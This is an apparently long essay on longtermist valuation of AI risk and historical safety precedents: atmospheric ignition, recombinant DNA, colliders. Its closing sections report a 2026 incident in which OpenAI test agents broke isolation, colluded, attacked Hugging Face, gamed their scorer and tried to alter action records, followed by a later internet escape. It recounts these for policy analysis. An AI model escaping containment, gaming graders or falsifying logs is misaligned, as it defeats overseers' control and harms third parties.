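Suppose an action raises the chance that the world enters some good, lasting state by p. Each year in this state is worth v more than a year outside it, and events that erase the difference happen at a rate of r a year. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt). Adding up v × e^(−rt) over all future years gives v/r, so the action has an expected value of pv/r. If r is 0.001, entering the good state is worth 1,000 years of it, and if r is 0.1, it is worth only ten years. An action that raises the chance by 1 percentage point therefore gains an expected ten years of the good state if r is 0.001, but only about five weeks if r is 0.1.

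Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses this kind of calculation to test whether concern for the far future is still justified when people cannot foresee it. His r covers events that destroy the good state and events that would have produced it anyway. If the good state is the survival of civilisation, a later catastrophe could destroy it, and another intelligent species could replace it if humans died out. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth if most mammals outlived humans, and roughly even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. If such replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth about 75 percent less than it seems.

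Tarsney thinks that people are limited more by a lack of knowledge than by a lack of power. Someone who knew the chances of every consequence of every action could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them. People are physically able to write such a book but don't know what to put in it.

Tarsney's example is a charity with $1 million. The money would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life if spent on public health in poor countries. The charity could instead try to make human extinction less likely, for instance by paying for research on new pathogens. He chooses a very low value of p. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by only 1 percentage point. A million dollars would pay ten people for a year, which is two trillionths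 of the work humanity will do over the 1,000 years, so p is 2 × 10^−14. He then counts only the benefits that come after those 1,000 years.

In Tarsney's steady-state model, people stay on Earth for up to 500 million years and produce the same value each year as today, which he puts at 6 billion years of healthy life. The expected value is p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r, where T is 500 million years. Unless r is extremely small, this is almost exactly pv/r.

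In his cubic-growth model, people start settling other stars in 1,000 years and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach after t years is n(st), where s is their speed and n(x) is the number of stars within a distance x of Earth. Each star supports 300 million people on average. If w is the yearly value of one settled star, the expected value is p × ∫ (v + w × n(st)) × e^(−rt) dt. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, and the integral of t³ × e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. Making the erasing events ten times rarer therefore multiplies the value by about 10,000 over much of the range, rather than by ten.

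The table gives the value of spending on survival as a multiple of the value of spending on public health.

| How often events erase the effect | People stay on Earth | People settle the galaxy and beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years (r = 0.01) | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| Once in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| Once in a million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
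| Once in 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

In the cubic model, spending on survival does more good than spending on public health if r, the annual rate of erasing events, is below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. In the steady-state model, r has to be below 0.000000012, or one event in 83 million years. Tarsney finds it plausible but not obvious that r is below the cubic threshold, and considers the steady-state threshold extremely demanding.

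The thresholds also depend on p, which is just as hard to measure. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety implies that $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. With that value of p, spending on survival is the better choice even if nobody ever leaves Earth, as long as erasing events happen less than once every 170 years or so.

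Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that people should average over its possible values. Suppose a skeptic gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one erasing event per million years. The chance of both is one in a million, and a millionth of 47 million is 47, so work on survival still has 47 times the expected value of work on public health. Tarsney also considers ships that travel at 80 percent of the speed of light, and descendants who use the energy of whole stars to run happy simulated minds. Including small probabilities for these scenarios raises the ratio to 160 billion. A reviewer of the paper suggested probabilities as low as 10^−1000 for such scenarios, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

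Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who maximises expected value. But on some reasonable views about the future, the case depends on unlikely conditions whose joint probability may be 10^−18 or less, and someone who rejects fanaticism could refuse to act on so small a chance. Tarsney also expects reforms of institutions or values to have a higher r than the prevention of extinction, since later people can repeal a reform, or adopt it themselves if nobody did so earlier. Most AI laws are reforms of this kind, unless they prevent a catastrophe.

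### If the danger never passes

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of human extinction makes reducing that risk less valuable. People who worry about AI usually think the risk is high, but many infer that reducing it must be enormously valuable.

Suppose each century humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, q. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − q)^i, so the expected value of the whole future is v × (1 − q)/q. This equals 4v if the risk is 20 percent a century and 999v if it is 0.1 percent.

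Suppose a government removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by fq. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v × (1 − q)/q for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/q. The gain is therefore fq × v/q, or fv. This doesn't depend on q, so halving a risk of 20 percent is worth as much as halving a risk of 2 percent. Even a government that removed all of this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one century, because the next century would be just as dangerous.

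A century of human life is still worth a great deal. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, $100 would save ten lives, 400 times as many as bednets, if the total risk were 0.1 percent in every century. If the total risk were 20 percent in every century, the future would contain far fewer people, and $100 would save 0.05 lives, twice as many as bednets. AI safety spending saves more lives than bednets in both versions of Thorstad's model, but in the pessimistic version the advantage is small enough that a modest error in the estimate could reverse it.

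Even if value grows over time, reducing risk is worth far less to someone who is pessimistic about risk. If each century is worth more than the last by the same amount, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains half of the present century's value when the risk is 20 percent per century, and 50 times the present century's value when it is 0.2 percent. Faster growth widens the gap. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5 times and almost 50,000 times the present century's value. Permanent institutions also help less than one might expect. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century gains only five ninths of a century's value if value stays constant.

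Thorstad's result is consistent with Tarsney's. A risk of 20 percent a century is about 0.0022 a year, roughly 16 times the break-even rate for Tarsney's spacefaring civilisation.

### A dangerous period that ends

Longtermists who think the risk is high reply that it will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a species has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. They argue that if humanity gets through this period, the risk will fall and a very long future will follow.

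Thorstad adds this to his model by setting the risk at q in each of N centuries, after which it drops to a lower level. If S is the expected value of the future once the risk has dropped, removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains f × q × (1 − q)^(N−1) × S, plus a small amount from the dangerous centuries themselves. The table shows the gain, in centuries of human life, from removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk.

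| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on every day of a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and may as well enjoy the time left.

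The figure of 160 centuries also depends on the present being exceptional. The risk has to fall 2,000-fold within 200 years, and humanity then has to last about 10,000 centuries on average. People alive now would be living during the two most dangerous centuries out of thousands.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none strong enough. People may become wiser and cooperate more, but even a single world government would have only about 20 times as many citizens to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's population, so its incentive to prevent extinction would be at most about 20 times larger. People may settle other planets, which would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes. But Toby Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all causes. A colony on Mars would also offer little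 protection from a hostile superintelligence.

The remaining reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that technology, more than consumption, drives the dangers that worry pessimists. He adds that safety research can be dangerous too, since a technology that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

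These objections show that nobody has established that the risk will fall, but they don't show that it will stay constant. Constant risk is also a bold forecast, since a 20 percent risk in every century gives humanity only an 11 percent chance of lasting another thousand years. A person unsure which forecast is right should average the values they imply, weighted by probability. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects constant risk, still gets a gain of about 16 centuries. To keep the value low, Thorstad would have to argue that a short dangerous period is very improbable, not merely unproven. He also leaves out the argument that AI could end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper.

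### How unusual the present would have to be

Although he helped build the case for longtermism, MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that the philosopher Derek Parfit was probably wrong to write that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then, instead of investing it for later.

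His main argument starts from a base rate. If 100 trillion people are still to live, a person who knows nothing else about their place among them has a one in 100 million chance of being one of the million most influential. If humanity settles the galaxy and a trillion trillion people follow, the chance is one in a million trillion. Raising the probability from one in 100 million to even 10 percent would require evidence about ten million times more likely if the person is one of that million than if they are not. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a ratio of about three, and the arguments that the present is unique are informal.

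MacAskill adds that a person who seems to have found such evidence has probably made a mistake. If a supposedly shuffled pack is dealt and every card comes out in order, it probably wasn't shuffled. People notice events in their own time much more than those of other centuries, and have often thought their own moment decisive. In the third century BCE, Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals at once because the chance was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The Qin dynasty fell about 15 years after unifying China, although the idea of a unified China has lasted.

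He also argues that an educated European in 1600, who believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and had no idea how long humanity might last, would have done better to leave money to people today than to try to improve the far future directly. People in 2400 may think the same of us. Money that earns 5 percent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so waiting would also give them far more to spend.

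MacAskill does accept that the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, so any person or group has a larger share of its resources, and can reach more of its members, than will be possible once people have spread between stars. Economic growth is also too fast to continue. At 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If dangerous or powerful inventions determine the future, people are more likely to come across them while technology is changing quickly. MacAskill thinks these facts make it plausible that the most influential people live within the next few thousand years, but give no good reason to single out those alive today.

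In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) calls MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous and rejects both of his arguments. Ord has proposed a different starting probability that favours people who live early. MacAskill answers that Ord's method depends heavily on the choice of reference class and would have led people to expect that the most influential time had already passed.

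The tiny base rate is a weaker objection than it looks. If a trillion trillion people are to come, a randomly chosen person has about a one in five trillion chance of being among the first 200 billion, yet everyone alive today is among them. People can see that they come early in history, so they do not have to guess their place in it. The important question is whether early people have more influence. A single catastrophe or permanent regime would give them more, because nobody who lived afterwards could make the same choice again.

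Governments also need only a weaker claim than Parfit's. A minister cannot save the power to regulate AI for a more important century, as a charity can with its money, so the minister only has to compare acting now with acting in the next few years or decades.

### What has lasted so far

Economists have looked for events whose effects are still measurable centuries later. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied a forced labour system that Spain ran in the Andes from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the system's boundary with districts just outside it. Almost two centuries after the system ended, households inside consumed about 25 percent less than those outside, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more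 common.

Dell also traced a mechanism, which began with Spain restricting large estates inside the boundary because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, landowners had secure property and the political influence to get roads built. The districts inside ended up with fewer roads and more subsistence farming.

Many other studies of this kind compare whole regions, and Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many of their findings may be spurious. Neighbouring places tend to share traits such as climate, income and religion, so two unrelated maps can appear to match. In 27 studies from leading journals, Kelly replaced the historical cause with artificial data that were random except that nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the artificial data often explained the present better than the real history did.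 Dell's comparison across a boundary is less vulnerable to this problem, but it still depends on the two sides having been alike before 1573.

Even a sound study of one lasting effect is little help in estimating r. If r were 0.01, so that every effect had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each year, about 15 percent would still survive after 190 years, and a researcher who searched for survivors would find plenty. Estimating r also requires counting the effects that disappeared. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that Japanese cities devastated by American bombing typically regained their relative size within about 15 years. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted less than 20 years. That suggests an r of around 0.05,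 although a new constitution often copies much of the old one.

The Spanish officials who drew Dell's boundary wanted silver and did not predict that their choice would affect the incomes of Peruvian farmers in the twenty-first century. An example of lasting but unpredicted effects does not help a longtermist who has to choose in advance. Written history is also only about 5,000 years long, while Tarsney's galactic case needs an average of 7,400 years between erasing events. The record can therefore provide little evidence that an institution will last long enough, although it can show that institutions of a certain kind usually collapse too soon.

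### Why AI might make institutions last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that the past record could stop being a guide. They claim that AGI could allow an institution to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them competently for millions, or perhaps trillions, of years.

In MacAskill's summary of how this might work, a dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AI system whose goal is to enforce it. The government gives the system control over the police and the military, which are made up of AI systems and robots designed to obey the constitution. It also stores copies of the original system in many places. As the working systems learn and change, officials or other AI systems reload an original copy to check that the working ones still have the same goals. This would be like asking James Madison what a clause of the American constitution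 means. Two countries that could inspect each other's systems might enforce a treaty in the same way.

Copies make accidental loss very unlikely. If each of five copies had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all five failing that year would be one in ten billion, and staff could replace failed copies while others still worked. But copies don't protect against a flaw they all share. If the government misunderstood what it had trained the original system to do, it would have preserved the mistake. The plan therefore requires developers to control an AI system's goals much more reliably than they can now.

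MacAskill answers the argument from history by saying that AI could remove the causes of past change. Rulers died and could not choose what their successors believed. New inventions, famines and foreign armies upset their plans. Digital minds would not age, and their owners could design the values of new ones. Invention would slow once most discoveries had been made, and a dominant power would have no rivals. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles. He thinks events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have effects that last as long as civilisation does, which gives the present much more weight than his 2020 paper did.

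MacAskill also suggests that rulers could start with a modest hold on power and extend it. A government sure of 10 years in office could use them to secure another 20, then use those to secure another 40. Ten such steps would cover about 10,000 years, but if each had a 90 percent chance of success, the government would have only about a 35 percent chance of completing all ten. For power to last indefinitely, each step must be safer than the one before. MacAskill gives reasons to expect this but no measurements.

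MacAskill's historical examples show that rulers want to entrench themselves, but they are weaker evidence that rulers succeed. The Albigensian Crusade helped wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. However, Mary I had Protestants burned in England, and Elizabeth I made the country Protestant again within a few years. The Khmer Rouge lost power in Cambodia in less than four years. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of his earlier book published on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, adds that he conflates two processes. One power might take over the world and forbid change, or competition among many might gradually favour whichever values spread best. Preventing a takeover would not stop the competition, so the two call for different policies.

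If lock-in is possible, it could bring about the fall in risk that Thorstad could not find, because a world government run with AI might suppress every dangerous technology. But lock-in would also make a bad government as durable as a good one.

Whether AI would remove the causes of change depends on what those causes were. Historians could investigate this by taking a large sample of regimes, including forgotten ones, and counting how many fell because a ruler died, an enemy invaded or a new technology spread, and how many fell because their own supporters quarrelled or changed their minds. If deaths, invasions and new technologies caused most of the failures, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument becomes much stronger. If supporters usually caused them, a longtermist has to explain why the people or machines running an AI-based government would not do the same.

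## Whether society can learn from mistakes before they become irreversible

Few mistakes last for centuries, because people usually notice the harm and change course. Flying became safe this way. Investigators traced crashes to their causes, and manufacturers and airlines made changes while passengers kept flying. Reasoning from precedent works well when a society can survive its errors, notice them, find their causes and still correct them. If AI meets these conditions, a government can let it develop and deal with problems as they arise, but otherwise the government may not get a chance to correct its mistakes.

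### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a survivable error can take a long time to correct. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and some doctors warned almost immediately that it could poison the public. But each person absorbed only a little, so researchers needed decades to measure the damage, and by then carmakers had designed engines around the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

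David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

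The dilemma gets worse the faster a technology spreads. Suppose the number of people who rely on an AI system doubles every six months, and researchers need three years to show that it does harm. By then, 64 times as many people rely on it. If the number doubled only every three years, twice as many would. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever errors can hurt people, which would leave time to learn.

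Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and to keep looking for signs of error after making them. A government follows this advice when it lets a few hospitals try an AI system under supervision, because it can withdraw permission. It can't reverse a company's decision to publish a model for anyone to download, because people keep their copies. The advice also helps little when an error would do all its damage at once. Scientists have faced that possibility several times, with no past case to consult.

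### Calculating whether the air would burn

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The explosion could heat nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, until its nuclei fused. If fusion then released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and work on the bomb continued. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), dated August 1946, a year after the first bombs had exploded.

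LA-602 compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to the air with the energy the air would radiate away. The reaction can sustain itself only if the ratio of losses to gains is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed a rate that they considered extravagantly high. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The lowest ratio was about 1.6, at temperatures that would require far bigger bombs than anyone was planning. They also identified another way for the air to lose energy that would stop the reaction even at those temperatures.

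This decision rested almost entirely on theory. Analogies were almost no help, because no familiar event heats a large volume of air to such temperatures. Experiments had established the general physics of nuclear collisions but not the rate of the reaction in question, and nobody could test the atmosphere on a small scale first. LA-602 ends by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

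The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe later rejected the use of probabilities and said that ignition was impossible. Bethe was right that the atmosphere would not ignite, but to apply a limit of three in a million, Compton would have needed to be almost certain that the physicists had left nothing out.

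Eight years after LA-602, weapon designers at the same laboratory failed to account for a reaction in a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They expected it to produce about 6 megatons, but when the United States tested it in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954, it produced 15. The designers had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to supply material for fusion and had treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as nearly inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which fed further reactions. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

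*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the designers understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high. But their model of the explosion was too narrow, and even the top of their predicted range, 8 megatons, was only about half the actual yield. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had allowed for error in their figure for one reaction by assuming an extreme value, but this method does not protect against a different reaction that nobody has considered.

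### Pausing recombinant DNA research

Biologists had no calculation like LA-602 when they learned to join DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

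In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. For riskier experiments, they recommended sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they kept a few experiments off limits.

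Researchers could predict little from theory about whether an altered bacterium would spread. Analogy was more useful, because laboratories could adapt their existing rules for handling dangerous germs. Experiments eventually contributed the most. Researchers could run a small, contained trial and use the result to decide on the next one. In one series, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

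No known disaster has come from this research, but that does not show how much the precautions achieved, because the danger may never have existed. The pause was also unusually easy to organise because few laboratories could do the work and most depended on public funders who could enforce the rules. The biologists lost some months of research, whereas an AI company that stops alone can lose customers and staff to its rivals.

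### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a letter in a science magazine raised the fear that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a reply meant to calm such fears, in which he dismissed black holes but mentioned "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of the same until they consumed the Earth. He called this "not plausible", but his reply seems to have started a new fear, and questions about strangelets soon filled the news.

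Physicists answered mainly with an analogy to cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying it. The analogy is imperfect because whatever a cosmic ray creates on the Moon keeps moving very fast and may pass through, while a collider smashes particles together head-on and could leave something slow enough to stay.

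A team of physicists tried to close this gap for RHIC by looking at head-on collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any strangelets from those collisions would eventually end up in new stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars limits how many strangelets there can be. The team put the risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. Ord and colleagues note that the argument took about 30 steps, and that a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere.

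The safety argument for RHIC contained a mistake that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this with data on when planets formed and put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original estimate.

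Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would not destroy the Earth, each meant to hold even if the previous one failed. Several theories predict that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If they are all wrong, a black hole would probably carry an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If black holes lose their charge, those made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth, but very dense stars would still trap them. Astronomers have observed such stars that are much older than they could be if trapped black holes consumed them quickly.

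*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by the collider's safety assessment group, uses measurements from RHIC, a smaller collider, as supporting evidence that the LHC would produce hardly any strangelets. Physicists could therefore learn from RHIC before starting the LHC, whereas the atomic bomb's designers could not run a smaller test of whether an explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

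### When the safety argument may be wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for one. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

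A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose the reported chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred. The total chance is then about 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

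More precise calculation then achieves very little. The table uses the same numbers and adds a second safety argument in the last two rows.

| Evidence for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One argument, which puts the risk at one in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same argument, with the risk recalculated as one in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Another argument that is also wrong in a tenth of the cases where the original is wrong | 1 in a million |
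| Another argument that is just as reliable and fails independently | About 1 in 90 million |

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model of retractions in biomedical journals, which suggests that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if readers checked every journal as closely as they check the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong.

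The chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong is much harder to estimate. People often reach a true conclusion by a faulty argument, as the RHIC physicists probably did. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. It was reasonable to ask for more checking, since the machine could have waited, but their argument was not evidence that the machine was dangerous.

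Ord and colleagues argue that the formula wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reason that, without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it. Greaves makes the same argument about the old lady at the roadside.

The formula matters most when someone claims that a risk is tiny, as when a developer claims to have shown that a new system is safe. It matters little to someone who already puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, because a small chance that the argument is flawed hardly changes that estimate.

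### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI developers have no theory that lets them calculate what a new model will do, and they lack natural evidence like the cosmic-ray collisions that physicists used to judge whether colliders were safe. Their position is closest to that of the biologists working on recombinant DNA in 1975, who had to learn from small trials under containment. This works only if the containment holds, the trials give warning of larger dangers, and someone with authority acts on the warning.

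In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, but NASA managers launched it anyway. The shuttle broke apart and all seven crew members died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the engineers' warning with warnings about AI, which also lack the support of large statistical trials. The paper argues that decision-makers often have to work with rough expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice.

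In July 2026, containment failed at OpenAI while the company was using hacking exercises to test tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full danger. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but according to Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Without being told to, about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

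*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises why the agents joined the attack. They had found a general way to cheat on the exercises within hours, but wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. The reason they gave most often for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

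METR and Redwood based these findings on about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked or how far the intrusion had gone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything when the reports came out in late August. The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

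Slow diffusion would not have prevented the break-in, because an internal research model carried out most of the attack.

### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When a few staff used it, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

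A much larger response followed in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models could use tools.

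OpenAI's new rules required stronger isolation and wider monitoring. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A company that pays this cost voluntarily may come under pressure to cut it if competitors do not pay it too.

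KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that an internal research model briefly got onto the internet in September through a misconfiguration. OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed on October 1 with no internet access during frontier training. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

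By November, OpenAI had let four outside organisations, including METR, work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out rules for each stage from training to release and describes a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### Whether the next warning will come in time

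These events can support the view that institutions learn. A limited harm exposed a weakness, OpenAI stopped work at considerable cost, and outsiders examined the records, much as investigators do after a plane crash. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for this view, because OpenAI acted on its researchers' doubts before the model reached customers.

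They can also support the view that companies act only once harm has occurred. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI wrote most of its main safety framework in 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical, so the company had considered them long before it built adequate protection against them. The September breach came after the August rules, and in October METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

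In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who took part in the investigation, called the July attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get." The attack was unusually easy to study because the agents wrote out their reasoning in readable words and mostly did not try to mislead anyone. More capable agents might reason in a form people cannot read and try to mislead them, which would leave investigators with much less evidence.

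A government that changes its rules after one serious AI failure runs a much smaller risk of irreversible harm than one that waits for a pattern. If one in ten such failures were irreversible, the chance that the first is reversible would be 90 percent, but the chance that the first five all are would be only 59 percent (0.9^5). Nobody knows the true fraction, and it could rise as AI systems become more capable.

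The incidents also affect how far anyone should trust a developer's assurances. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company hopes to build towards full safety cases, which are structured arguments based on evidence, but admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Ord and colleagues' formula takes into account the chance that the argument in such a case is flawed. OpenAI's isolation failed twice in three months, so one in a thousand would be far too low an estimate of that chance. If the chance were one in ten, and a flaw led to disaster one time in a hundred, the overall risk would be at least one in a thousand, however small the risk calculated in the safety case.

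Several layers of protection would lower this risk, as they did for the LHC, but only if the layers fail independently. During the July attack, some agents tried to alter records of their actions, apparently without success. An agent that could escape its isolation and falsify the records would defeat two layers at once.

A government can't tell whether companies are learning by counting incidents. If a company goes from detecting 20 percent of its incidents to 80 percent, it will report four times as many even if its models behave exactly as before. The government would learn more from who notices a problem and how long the company takes to respond to the first sign of it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* gives a discouraging example from September. The outside evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to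 hack into a Department of Education website, and OpenAI had not confirmed it.

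## How a decision-maker can weigh the two

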